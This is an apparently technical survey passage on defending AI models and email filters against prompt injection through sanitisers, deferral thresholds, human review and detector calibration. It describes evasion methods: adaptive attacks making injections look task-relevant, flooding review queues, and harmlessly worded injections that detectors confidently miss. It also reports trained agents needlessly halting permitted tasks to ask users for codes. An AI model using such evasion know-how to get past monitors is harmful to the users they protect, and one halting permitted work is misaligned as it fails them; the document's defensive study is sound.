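The gate prevented all damage to clean documents but lost most of the protection. It used a single cutoff, so the experiment isn't a controlled test of an uncertain band. A controlled test would run the same sanitiser on the same traffic with and without the band. Prompt Guard would also be a poor choice for setting the band, because its scores typically fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, according to the guidance that Wang and colleagues followed. A band between those values would send few inputs to the sanitiser.

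### Requests with no harmless part

Some inputs are harmful as a whole. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, deleting the harmful part leaves nothing to answer. A rewrite might remove the words that made the request look suspicious but keep its purpose. DataFilter wouldn't inspect the request, because it treats the user's words as trusted and cleans only the accompanying data.

For such inputs R is zero, and the survival rate measured on injections doesn't apply. A cascade that screens for both injections and prohibited requests therefore has to distinguish between the two. A single attack probability of 0.3 isn't enough to decide whether to clean the input or send it to a different second stage.

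Planted falsehoods are a related problem. Geng and colleagues give the example of a sentence recommending a malicious software package. The sentence contains no instruction for PISanitizer to find, but the assistant may still repeat the recommendation.

### Attacks on the sanitiser

A language model that cleans a text has to read it, so the text can mislead the model. Datta and colleagues note that models asked to paraphrase a document often carry out the injected task instead. SONAR's inference model produces only scores, so it can't carry out an instruction, but an attacker can still search for wording that scores well.

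Wang and colleagues first tried hand-written attacks addressed to DataFilter itself, such as a request to output the injected instruction as clean data. At most 1% succeeded. They then used a much stronger attack, in which a language model that knows about the system and its defences repeatedly revises the injection. On AgentDojo, this attack succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 93% with PromptArmor and 83% with DataFilter. Some of the successful injections were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter reads the user's request to avoid removing instructions relevant to the task, and attackers can exploit this by making an injection seem relevant.

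PISanitizer kept attack success to 4% or less against six attacks designed to evade it. Two of these used automated search to reduce the attention that the injected words received. Geng and colleagues didn't test PISanitizer against the attack that defeated DataFilter, so these results don't establish that it is the more robust of the two.

### Deletions that change the meaning

Geng and colleagues examined 13 AgentDojo tasks that PISanitizer had affected. In 11 of them, the document contained a harmless instruction that the agent needed, such as a request to pay a bill by transfer to a particular account. The same sentence could be an attack if the account belonged to someone else, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell a harmless instruction from an attack.

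*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes a similar failure in models trained to resist injections. A website may tell an agent to confirm a password change by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. The trained models sometimes stopped at this step and asked the user for the code, although they had permission to finish the task and could have read the code themselves. A sanitiser that deletes every instruction would cause the same problem for an agent without this training.

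Deletion can also reverse what a document means. If an email reads "Don't ship the order yet. The new address is below", and the sanitiser removes the first sentence because it is a command, the assistant may ship the order at once. A visible marker where text was removed would at least alert the assistant to the gap. For sensitive actions such as payments, Geng and colleagues suggest using the sanitiser to locate the instruction and asking a person to confirm it.

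## Sending uncertain inputs to human reviewers

Unlike a sanitiser that deletes instructions, a person can see that the security trainer's email quotes an attack to explain it. But people work slowly, and a team can't hire more of them every time traffic rises. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. A team with human reviewers therefore usually works out how many reviews it has capacity for, then sets the thresholds to match.

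### A budget of 500 reviews a day

Suppose the email filter's reviewers can read 500 emails a day, or 0.5% of its traffic. The band from 0.2 to 0.8 defers 800 a day, so the backlog grows by 300 a day. After ten days it holds 3,000, and a newly deferred email waits six days.

The team can lower the upper threshold until only 500 emails fall inside the band. Since 550 emails a day score between 0.2 and 0.5, the new threshold is a little below 0.5, say 0.45. Suppose 130 of these 500 emails are attacks. With the fallible reviewer from earlier sections, who blocks 10% of benign emails and allows 5% of attacks, the filter now blocks 217 benign emails a day instead of 100 and misses about 107 attacks instead of 115. Raising the lower threshold would also save 300 reviews, but the filter would allow those emails, and more than a fifth of them are attacks.

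The new thresholds work only on an ordinary day. If traffic doubles and the mix stays the same, they defer 1,000 emails. Deferring a fixed 0.5% of emails would also defer 1,000, so the share has to fall to 0.25% to keep the number at 500. The filter can't rank a day's emails until the day is over, so an engineer would set the band from the last hour's scores and keep updating it.

Setting both thresholds by rank is dangerous. On an ordinary day, the filter blocks the top 0.95% of emails and defers the next 0.5%. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 extra emails that all score above 0.8. Now 1,950 emails score above 0.45, but the top 0.95% is only 960 emails and the next 0.5% is 505. The filter would allow the other 485, which it would normally block. A safer rule keeps the lower threshold at a fixed number and moves only the upper one to fill the reviewers' time.

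### When the queue overflows

If nobody changes the thresholds when traffic doubles, 500 deferred emails get no review that day. The team can allow, block or hold them for later. The table uses the earlier costs of 100 for a missed attack, 1 for a blocked benign email and 0.5 for a review.

| Treatment of the 500 emails | Attacks let through | Benign emails blocked | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 130 | 0 | 13,000 |
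| Block | 0 | 370 | 370 |
| Hold and review later | 6.5 | 37 | 937, plus the cost of delay |

Blocking does the least harm even if delay does none, because with these harm values the filter should block anything above 0.068. If a missed attack counted as only 5 units of harm, holding the emails would do 320 units plus the harm from delay, and blocking them would still do 370. Holding would then be better if a late email did less than about a tenth of the harm of a blocked one.

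An attacker can exploit whichever rule the team chooses. If the filter allows the overflow, an attacker can fill the queue with borderline emails and then send the real attack. If it blocks the overflow, filling the queue blocks legitimate emails that need review.

Holding also creates a backlog that may never clear. If traffic stays doubled for five days, 2,500 emails pile up. When traffic returns to normal, reviewers receive 500 emails a day and read 500, so every deferred email from then on waits five days. If the team had chosen a band that defers 400 emails on an ordinary day, the backlog would reach 1,500 and clear 15 days after traffic returned to normal.

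*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) shows how much turnaround can depend on reviewers having a little spare time. It describes a simulator that replays Facebook's past review jobs through its queues under different staffing plans. In one example, reviewers in Texas had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Moving another queue to them raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and average turnaround rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. The reviewers went from being busy 96.4% of the time to 99.6%, which left them too little spare time to absorb a short rush.

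Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that narrows the band as the queue fills. In their model, the classifier keeps or removes each post at once, and a wrong decision does harm for as long as people would have viewed the post. The rule defers a post if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected harm per period of the classifier's better decision, ℓ is the number of periods for which people view the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a constant. With two outcomes, r is min(p·C_FN, (1−p)·C_FP), the same measure that Franc and colleagues use to rank inputs for deferral.

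Suppose β·ℓ is 500 for the email filter. With 100 emails waiting, the rule defers emails with an r of at least 0.2, so the band runs from 0.002 to 0.8. With 400 waiting, r must be at least 0.8, and the band shrinks to between 0.008 and 0.2. As the queue grows, the rule stops deferring the highest-scoring emails first and continues to defer those with scores near 0.0099, where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss.

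Lykouris and Weng prove that the rule's average excess loss grows only with the square root of the longest viewing time, whereas the loss from using the classifier alone grows in proportion to it. In their simulations, the rule also did much better than rules that ignore the queue. They assume reviewers are always right, so a band used in practice would need to be narrower.

### Reviewing the most uncertain or the most toxic

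A moderation team can send reviewers the comments its classifier scores as most uncertain or the ones it scores as most toxic. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) made an early systematic comparison of the two approaches in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained five versions of BERT, a small language model, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where 9.6% were toxic. They tested the models on more of these comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. One version was the plain model, and the others estimated their uncertainty in more elaborate ways, such as averaging ten separately trained copies.

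One strategy ranked comments by the toxicity score p, and the other by p(1−p), which is highest when p is 0.5. A simulated moderator who never erred then reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. *Review efficiency* is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong. Because the moderator is perfect, review efficiency equals the gain in accuracy on deferred inputs in Rafe and Das's identity.

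On an ordinary day, the email filter's first stage would misclassify 250 of the 800 emails scoring between 0.2 and 0.8, so the review efficiency in that range is 31%. It would also wrongly block 50 of the 650 emails scoring above 0.8, where the review efficiency is 8%. Correcting those 50 errors would release benign emails but wouldn't stop any attacks.

Kivlichan and colleagues report that ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and the combined AUROC by about 0.01. The AUROC gain is small partly because the classifiers already scored 0.97 on Wikipedia comments. Even there, changing the review strategy improved the combined AUROC more than any change of model did.

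Reviewing the most uncertain comments wasn't always more efficient. On the news comments, with ordinary training, reviewing the 2% of comments scored most toxic found more errors than reviewing the most uncertain 2%. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because false alarms outnumbered missed toxic comments. Reviewing everything the classifier flags catches all the false alarms but none of the toxic comments it missed.

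Better training sometimes improved accuracy as much as human review did. Focal loss raised the plain model's accuracy on Wikipedia comments from 92.3% to 94.8%, about the same gain as sending 10% of comments to the perfect moderator. However, focal loss also made the model's uncertainty a slightly less reliable indicator of its remaining errors.

### When only a moderator may remove content

Ranking by uncertainty assumes that the classifier can remove obvious cases itself, but some platforms remove content only with a moderator's approval. On those platforms, a comment scoring 0.97 for toxicity stays up until somebody reviews it, so a higher score makes review more urgent.

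If the email filter worked this way, reviewing the 550 emails scored between 0.2 and 0.5 would stop about 142 attacks, while reviewing the 460 scored above 0.95 would stop 418. Each review stops an attack with probability p(1−b), where b is the reviewer's miss rate, so the team should start with the highest scores if all attacks do equal harm. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such platforms review a mixture of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty content. Reviewing the uncertain content could help the team find where the classifier fails, but it would stop fewer attacks per review.

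Son, Lew and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, distinguish two settings in which a platform needs only one of the two thresholds:

- *Content that users have reported* is likely to be harmful. The classifier removes the clear violations, and moderators review the rest.
- *All newly posted content* is too much for moderators to read. The classifier lets clearly harmless posts skip review, and moderators review the rest.

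Their classifier scores a post separately for several kinds of harm, each with its own threshold. They choose the thresholds to automate as many decisions as possible while keeping precision, the share of automated decisions that are correct, above a target, which they suggest should be at least human precision. The table gives their method's best results on a Korean hate-speech dataset with nine kinds of harm.

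| Target precision | Harmful posts removed automatically | Harmless posts that skip review |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 94.4% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 16.8% |
| 97.5% | 74.5% | 14.4% |

Clearing harmless posts was much harder than removing harmful ones, because a harmless post has to pass all nine thresholds to skip review. The thresholds appear to have been tuned and scored on the same posts, so results on new posts would probably be somewhat worse.

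A precision target works for removal but can be useless for clearing ordinary traffic. If 1% of emails are attacks, a filter that allows everything is right 99% of the time and meets even the strictest target in the table. The team should set the lower threshold by limiting the share of attacks missed.

### How well confidence finds the errors

Hu's test of six general-purpose models also shows how much of a review budget goes to items the model got wrong when reviewers take the half on which each model is least confident. Gemma-2-9B made errors on 17.3% of all items. Errors in the half it kept made up 4.2% of all items, so reviewers received the other 13.1%, or 76% of the errors. The last two columns of the table show this calculation for each model.

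| Model | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, kept half | Errors sent to review | Review efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% | 60% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% | 40% |

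Choosing half the items at random would send reviewers 50% of the errors. OLMo did only a little better than that, while the larger Qwen model sent them 84%, although the two have almost the same ECE. (Hu treats the larger Qwen's results as indicative, because they come from a single run at mixed numerical precision.)

Review efficiency alone would favour the wrong models. Llama has the highest review efficiency because it makes so many mistakes that reviewers find them in almost any group of inputs they check. A team comparing first-stage models should count the errors that remain after review, with missed attacks separate from false alarms.

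Most teams also can't review anywhere near half the items. When reviewers took only the fifth of items on which the model was least confident, they received 42% of Gemma's errors and 28% of OLMo's, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Hu didn't test a review rate as low as 0.5%.

### Errors and contested content

Some inputs are uncertain because people disagree about them. Readers may differ on whether a sarcastic comment is abuse, for example, and more training data will not settle the question. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence identifies comments that people disagree about. It used 142,658 news-site comments, each labelled with the share of raters who called it toxic, and a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

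Yadav measured disagreement by the entropy of the raters' votes, which is highest when they split evenly. A good signal should identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. For decision risk, Yadav set a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for review, and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the chance that it is toxic. A good signal should identify the comments for which an automatic decision has the highest expected penalty. Yadav averaged the penalty over different amounts of review.

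Yadav compared two signals. The first is how close the model's toxicity score is to 0.5. The second, the "spread", is the average uncertainty of the answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment is an insult or a threat.

| Signal | Finding disagreement (AUROC) | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score near 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread over six questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
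| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |

Overall, the model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed, and it was sometimes high on comments that divided them. For example, the model gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to a sarcastic comment that only 30% of raters called toxic. A review queue that selected only low-confidence comments would miss many like this one.

Selecting comments by the spread found contested ones but hardly reduced the loss. If the raters split evenly on a comment, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as the loss assigned to a review, so reviewing it doesn't reduce the loss.

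Ranking by confidence gave a lower cost largely by accident. With these costs, the cutoff between leaving and removing should be 1/6 (about 0.17). The model overestimates toxicity, and its score of 0.5 corresponds to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which is fairly close to that cutoff. When Yadav recalibrated the scores and sent the comments nearest to 0.5 for review, the cost rose to 0.554, higher than with random selection. Ranking the comments by the expected cost of the better automatic decision, the r in the queue rule above, using the recalibrated scores, gave a cost of 0.505.

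The spread does not always identify disagreement well. Its AUROC for disagreement fell to 0.52 when the six questions were replaced with three about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person. It was also 0.52 when the original approach was applied to hate speech from another platform. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, the classifier's own confidence identified disagreement better (0.75) than the spread did (0.68), though Perspective had been trained on these comments.

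A team should therefore rank inputs by r to catch serious mistakes, using scores calibrated on its own traffic. To settle contested content, it needs a signal that it has checked against real disagreement among raters, and perhaps a separate queue for whoever writes the policy. Prompt injections rarely need the second queue. The trainer's email, for example, is hard for the classifier to label, but most people who read it would agree that it is harmless.

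### Agreement and fatigue

Reviewers' error rates are hard to measure because teams often treat the reviewer's decision as the correct answer. A team can give some emails to two reviewers and count how often they agree. Suppose both have the fallible reviewer's error rates, 10% on benign emails and 5% on attacks, and make mistakes independently. They would agree on 82% of benign emails (0.9² + 0.1²) and 90.5% of attacks (0.95² + 0.05²). Over the 800 emails scoring between 0.2 and 0.8, they would agree on 85%, although each would be right on 92%.

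Agreement between reviewers can also overstate their accuracy, because the same disguise can fool both of them. Makhijani and colleagues mention CLARA, a Facebook system that combines many reviewers' decisions to estimate their error rates and the true share of harmful content.

A second reviewer can reduce misses. If the team blocks an email whenever either reviewer would, the miss rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, again assuming independent mistakes. But the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 19%, and 500 reviews cover only 250 emails.

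Few recent published studies measure moderators' fatigue, so a team would need to measure it in its own reviewers. It could add emails with known answers to the queue and compare the miss rate early and late in a shift. An increase in the miss rate from 5% to 10% would lower the best upper threshold from 0.068 to 0.037.

### Deference to the first stage's verdict

Reviewers who see the classifier's verdict may follow it when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had different kinds of AI help with raters who had none. When the AI was wrong, seeing its judgement and confidence significantly lowered raters' odds of a correct label, by about 30%. That would take a reviewer who is right 80% of the time without help down to 74%. Seeing the judgement with the AI's evidence and reasoning, but not its confidence, lowered the odds by 54%, which would take the same reviewer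 down to 65%. Seeing the judgement alone had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was also negative, so this isn't good evidence that showing only the verdict is safe.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is closer to a cascade because it gave people 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, though the tasks weren't content moderation. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right. When the first choice was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. Giving people parts of the problem to solve without showing the AI's answers didn't produce the same imbalance.

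In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), legal reviewers followed some of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. However, that assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement they checked, whereas in the email filter's band, the first stage is right on only 69% of emails and the reviewer on 92%.

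Suppose the reviewer sees the first stage's verdict and adopts it in a fifth of the cases where they would have disagreed. For scores between 0.2 and 0.5, the first stage wrongly calls 150 attacks safe. The reviewer alone would catch 142.5 of these, but now misses 28.5 of those catches. For scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the first stage's correct verdicts lead the reviewer to catch 1.5 attacks they would have missed. The reviewer therefore misses 42 attacks a day instead of 15, and accuracy on the band falls from 92% to 87%.

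The simplest precaution is to hide the score and verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The score can still determine the order of the queue. If reviewers need to see the verdict to work quickly, the team can measure the harm of showing it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on reporting illegal content that compares people's accuracy and speed when the AI's output is correct and when it is wrong. With a similar design for the email filter, the team could show reviewers some deliberately wrong verdicts on emails with known answers and compare their miss rate with that of reviewers who saw no verdict.

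## Attacks that score as confidently safe

Reviewers can correct only the inputs that the first stage defers. On an ordinary day, the email filter allows 100 attacks that score below 0.2, and even perfect reviewers would miss them. Suppose attackers find a new style of injection and send 500 emails that all score 0.01. The filter then allows 600 attacks without review, but the review queue looks the same as usual.

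Confident misses like these are possible because a score near 0.5 means that an input has some features of attacks and some of harmless text, not that it is unfamiliar. The trainer's email scores 0.40 because it mixes office prose with phrases common in attacks. If a new attack has none of the features that the classifier learned to associate with attacks, only its harmless features affect the score, so it scores close to the parcel question.

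*Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage screening for web attacks, treats deferral as the useful outcome when the first stage doesn't recognise an attack. A filter that defers only what looks suspicious won't reliably defer such attacks. For example, in *False Floors* (2026), a study of systems that route requests between models, one model flagged 99% to 100% of attacks written with three templates, 45% with a fourth and 6.7% with a fifth. Attacks written with the fifth template also succeeded most often.

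### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

*Confidently Wrong* measured how confident three released detectors are about the attacks they miss. The detectors were ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, the study set a threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to five test sets. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed on the four sets that contain attacks.

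| Test set | Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 86M | Prompt Guard 22M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct injections | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Injections in documents, harmful content | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Injections in documents, harmless wording | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The fifth set has 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. The detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of them.

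The false-negative rate ranges from 0.01 to 0.97, but the detectors' confidence in their misses hardly varies. Wherever a detector missed at least ten attacks, it gave the missed attacks an average probability of 0.99 to 1.00 of being safe. This was true even of the direct injections, which came from the same collection as the prompts used to set the thresholds.

Those confidence figures partly result from how the study defined a miss. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so any attack that the 86M Prompt Guard missed had to score below 0.004, which guarantees a confidence above 0.996. The missed attacks did score well below the thresholds on average, in some cases by a factor of thirty. But the figures exclude attacks that scored just above a threshold, which matter to a cascade because its lower threshold is usually much higher.

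The 86M Prompt Guard gave all 150 harmlessly worded injections an average score of 0.003. Scores cannot be negative, so at most about 2% of the injections scored 0.2 or more. A cascade that deferred only scores from 0.2 to 0.8 would therefore let nearly all of them through without review, including most of the 31% that the study counts as caught.

The attack samples are small. With only 60 harmful injections in documents, the 95% interval for the 86M model's miss rate runs from 12% to 33%. All the injections in documents come from one benchmark, BIPIA, and appear at the end of the document.

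An injection can take over the task in harmless words, for example by telling the assistant to answer in another language or in code. A further experiment suggests that the detectors respond more to harmful content than to planted instructions. ProtectAI's average score for harmlessly worded instructions was 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length didn't lower the score, so length doesn't explain the drop.

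About 40% of the document injections worked when the study ran them on two small open language models. Those that ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. Attacks adapted to a detector evaded it even more often than these did.

### Calibration error on attacks alone

A team that checks only pooled calibration error can overlook all this. *Confidently Wrong* therefore also computes the error on attacks alone. The true label of every attack is 1, so the gap in each bin is 1 minus the average score there, and the weighted sum over the bins reduces to

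attack-only calibration error = 1 − average score of the attacks.

For the 86M Prompt Guard on harmful injections in documents, this was 0.907, while the pooled ECE on the same scores was 0.062. A simplified version of that test set, with the same numbers of attacks and benign documents, reproduces both figures:

| Inputs | Number | Score of each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 60 | 0.093 |
| Benign documents | 778 | 0.003 |

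All 838 scores fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1. Their average is 0.009 and the share of attacks is 0.072, so the pooled ECE is about 0.062. The attacks score 0.093 on average, so the attack-only error is 0.907. With ten times as many benign documents, the pooled ECE falls to 0.004 but the attack-only error stays the same.

*Confidently Wrong* proves that, in general, m confidently missed attacks among N inputs add at most m/N to a detector's pooled ECE. The 100 attacks that the email filter allows each day can therefore add at most 0.001.

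The name "calibration error" is slightly misleading, however, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a large attack-only error. The "calibrated" scores in the first section had an ECE of zero, but their five harmful inputs scored 0.52 on average, so their attack-only error is 0.48. If 1% of emails are attacks and every email scores 0.01, the scores are calibrated and the attack-only error is 0.99. The measure also doesn't reflect how well the scores rank attacks above benign inputs. In the table above, a threshold of 0.05 would separate the attacks from the benign documents without error. A team running a cascade learns more from the share of known attacks that score below the cascade's lower threshold.

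### Deferring 92% of inputs to miss 1% of attacks

In a study at eBay, Lan and colleagues measured how many inputs a cascade must defer to reduce its false-negative rate to 1%. The first stage was one of the two Prompt Guard models or Jev, a commercial model that its maker trains to give calibrated probabilities. The second stage was GPT-5.5, a large general-purpose model that they asked for the probability that an input was an attack. They deferred the most uncertain of their 47,611 inputs first and continued until the whole cascade missed at most 1% of attacks.

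The last column below gives the deferral rate of an ideal cascade, one that defers only attacks the first stage would miss at a cutoff of 0.5 and reviews them perfectly. This column does not come from the study.

| First stage | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Deferral rate needed | Benign inputs blocked | Ideal deferral rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 86M | 39,119 | 91.89% | 40.6% | 81% |
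| Prompt Guard 22M | 38,135 | 92.45% | 43.7% | 79% |
| Jev | 27,231 | 92.55% | 45.8% | 56% |

Temperature scaling left the results for both Prompt Guard models unchanged, but it raised the average score of the attacks that the 86M model missed from 0.011 to 0.287. With a fixed band from 0.2 to 0.8, many of those attacks would now go to review, along with every benign input that had similar raw scores.

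The high deferral rates depend heavily on the test set. Attacks make up 88.2% of the inputs, and the 86M Prompt Guard misses 93% of them at a cutoff of 0.5, so even an ideal cascade would have to defer 81% of the inputs. At least 11,200 of the inputs Jev deferred were attacks that it would have blocked at a cutoff of 0.5. If Jev had deferred nothing that scored above 0.5, its deferral rate would have fallen to 69% or less.

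The result for benign inputs is more relevant to ordinary traffic. The cascade with the 86M model deferred about 43,750 inputs, and the test set has 41,981 attacks, so at least 1,769 of the 5,630 benign inputs (31%) went to review. If the email filter's benign traffic were deferred at the same rate, it would produce more than 31,000 reviews a day.

The false alarms come mainly from the reviewer, GPT-5.5. Lan and colleagues chose its threshold, 0.053, to avoid missing attacks. On the 1,000 examples used to set the threshold, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but blocked 98.6% of benign inputs. If it behaved the same way in the main test, replacing it with a reviewer that blocked only 10% of the benign inputs it received would have cut the share of benign inputs blocked with the 86M model from 41% to between 4% and 13%.

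Raising GPT-5.5's threshold would not have achieved this without missing more attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocked 13.0% of the benign inputs in the main test but missed 17.1% of the attacks. The cascade therefore has two separate faults. The first stage gives so many attacks low scores that nearly everything needs review, and the reviewer can't catch 99% of attacks without also blocking most benign inputs.

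Lan and colleagues used the same costs as the email example and found an average cost of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input would have lowered the average to 0.12, because so few of the inputs are benign. They warn against applying the pooled costs to real deployments. They give no confidence intervals, so the small differences between the three deferral rates don't establish that one first stage is better than another.

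### Fewer deferrals as accuracy falls

A drop in the first stage's accuracy may not lengthen the review queue. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested this with image classifiers. A small network decided each image itself if its highest class probability was at least 0.7, and otherwise passed the image to a larger one. They trained both on clean pictures and then tested them on degraded ones. The cascade failed in three ways:

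- *The small network deferred the wrong images.* With mild noise on pictures from ten classes, the large network was right on 84% and the small one on 67%, so deferral could still have helped. But a measure of how well the cascade chose what to defer, which is 0 for random choice and 1 for ideal choice, fell from 0.69 on clean pictures to about 0.35 on noisy ones.
- *Both networks failed.* With heavy noise on pictures from 100 classes, each was right less than 10% of the time, so deferral had almost nothing to offer.
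- *The small network deferred less.* When pictures from the ten classes degraded gradually over 30 frames, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The deferral rate also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%.

The last result is the most worrying for a safety team, because the team could mistake a shorter queue for easier traffic. The experiments used blur, noise and weather effects, though, with no attacker trying to lower the deferral rate. Mitra and colleagues also report variation between kinds of damage but not between training runs.

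Attackers may also do the opposite and flood the review queue with borderline inputs. *Escalate or Close* limits deferral with a benign budget, the largest share of benign traffic that may go to the second stage. A team can set this budget using ordinary traffic, but it doesn't limit how many reviews an attacker can cause. A cap on reviews per sender would help if the flood comes from a few accounts. Widening the band to catch more of the confident misses makes flooding easier, because more kinds of input qualify for review.

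### Lowering the lower threshold

Widening the deferral band downwards is a fix for confident misses if the missed attacks still score above most benign inputs. On GuardChain's unseen sources, a wider band helped but still left most attacks outside it.

The frozen thresholds in *Confidently Wrong* give a harder test, because they are about as low as a deferral band could reasonably start. The table shows how many of the 150 harmlessly worded injections and the 778 benign documents a cascade would defer if it deferred everything that scored above these thresholds. The last row is Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether an input contains an injection.

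| First stage | Attacks deferred | Benign documents deferred | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 22M | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |

Choosing inputs at random would defer equal shares of attacks and benign documents. ProtectAI does worse than random, deferring a smaller share of attacks than of benign documents. The 86M Prompt Guard does somewhat better than random. At the email filter's attack rate, it would send about 14,700 emails a day to review, and one in 48 of them would be an attack, compared with three in eight in the original band from 0.2 to 0.8.

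Qwen2.5-7B misses 80.5% of these attacks at its frozen threshold, but judging by its AUROC, it still ranks most of them above most benign documents. Lowering its threshold should therefore catch many more attacks with a modest amount of review. The measurements support a wider band only where the first stage still ranks the new attacks well, which a team can check with a few dozen labelled examples. However, a model with seven billion parameters takes a lot of compute for a first stage.

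### Deferring inputs because they are unfamiliar

A cascade can also defer inputs that lie too far from the training data, whatever their attack probability. A novelty detector measures that distance. An attack scoring 0.01 could then still reach a reviewer.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built such a detector after finding that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts under three kinds of jailbreak. Their own guard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model. They represent each prompt as a list of numbers f taken from one of the model's last layers, and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

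d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes how the training prompts vary around their averages. If each prompt were a single number, d would be the number of standard deviations from the average. The detector flags a prompt if the smaller of its two distances exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances.

In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that false-alarm rate, the detector would add about 3,400 reviews a day to the email filter's 800.

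Yang and colleagues trained the detector to recognize unfamiliar inputs by separating ordinary prompts from 17,176 jailbreaks, so the ten test attacks may not have been very new to it. The ordinary training prompts were also all under 100 characters, so the detector could have identified many jailbreaks by their length. The test included no unfamiliar benign inputs, such as a long contract or a customer message in a new language, which would probably make up most of the extra reviews in practice.

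*Confidently Wrong* also found that unfamiliarity did not predict which attacks the detectors would miss. A classifier trained to distinguish the original attacks from those in each of the other three sets was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. But it distinguished the jailbreaks as easily as the document injections, although the detectors caught most of the jailbreaks and missed most of the injections. And a single planted line in an otherwise normal email may not make the email look unfamiliar.

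There is evidence that novelty detection finds disguised jailbreaks, but not yet that deferring unfamiliar inputs catches more attacks than choosing the same number of inputs for review by another rule. A team could test this by comparing the two rules, with the same number of reviews for each, on traffic that includes new kinds of benign input.

### A further check with different errors

The team could also run another classifier on the inputs that the first stage allows. This helps more if the two classifiers miss different attacks. Suppose the new classifier would miss 20% of attacks on its own. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it misses 20 of the 100 attacks that the email filter allowed. If it repeats the first stage's verdict on half of them, it misses 60, and if it always does so, it misses all 100. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses this kind of model, rather than measurements,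 to argue that a second stage should differ in substance, such as in its provider or in the evidence it examines, because two prompts for the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) measures a cascade of this type. A second classifier examines every request that the first would allow, and the cascade flags a request if either classifier does. In one test, this raised the detection rate from 88.0% to 92.3% and the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. The second classifier examined 58.1% of requests, but on traffic like the email filter's it would have to examine about 97%.

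With the same changes in both rates, the email filter would stop about 43 more attacks a day and block about 1,700 more benign emails. At the earlier costs, that is a gain of about 2,600 before the cost of running the second classifier. Spread over nearly 97,000 emails, the gain is less than 0.03 per email. A cheap model could cost less than that to run, but a human reviewer at 0.5 would cost more.

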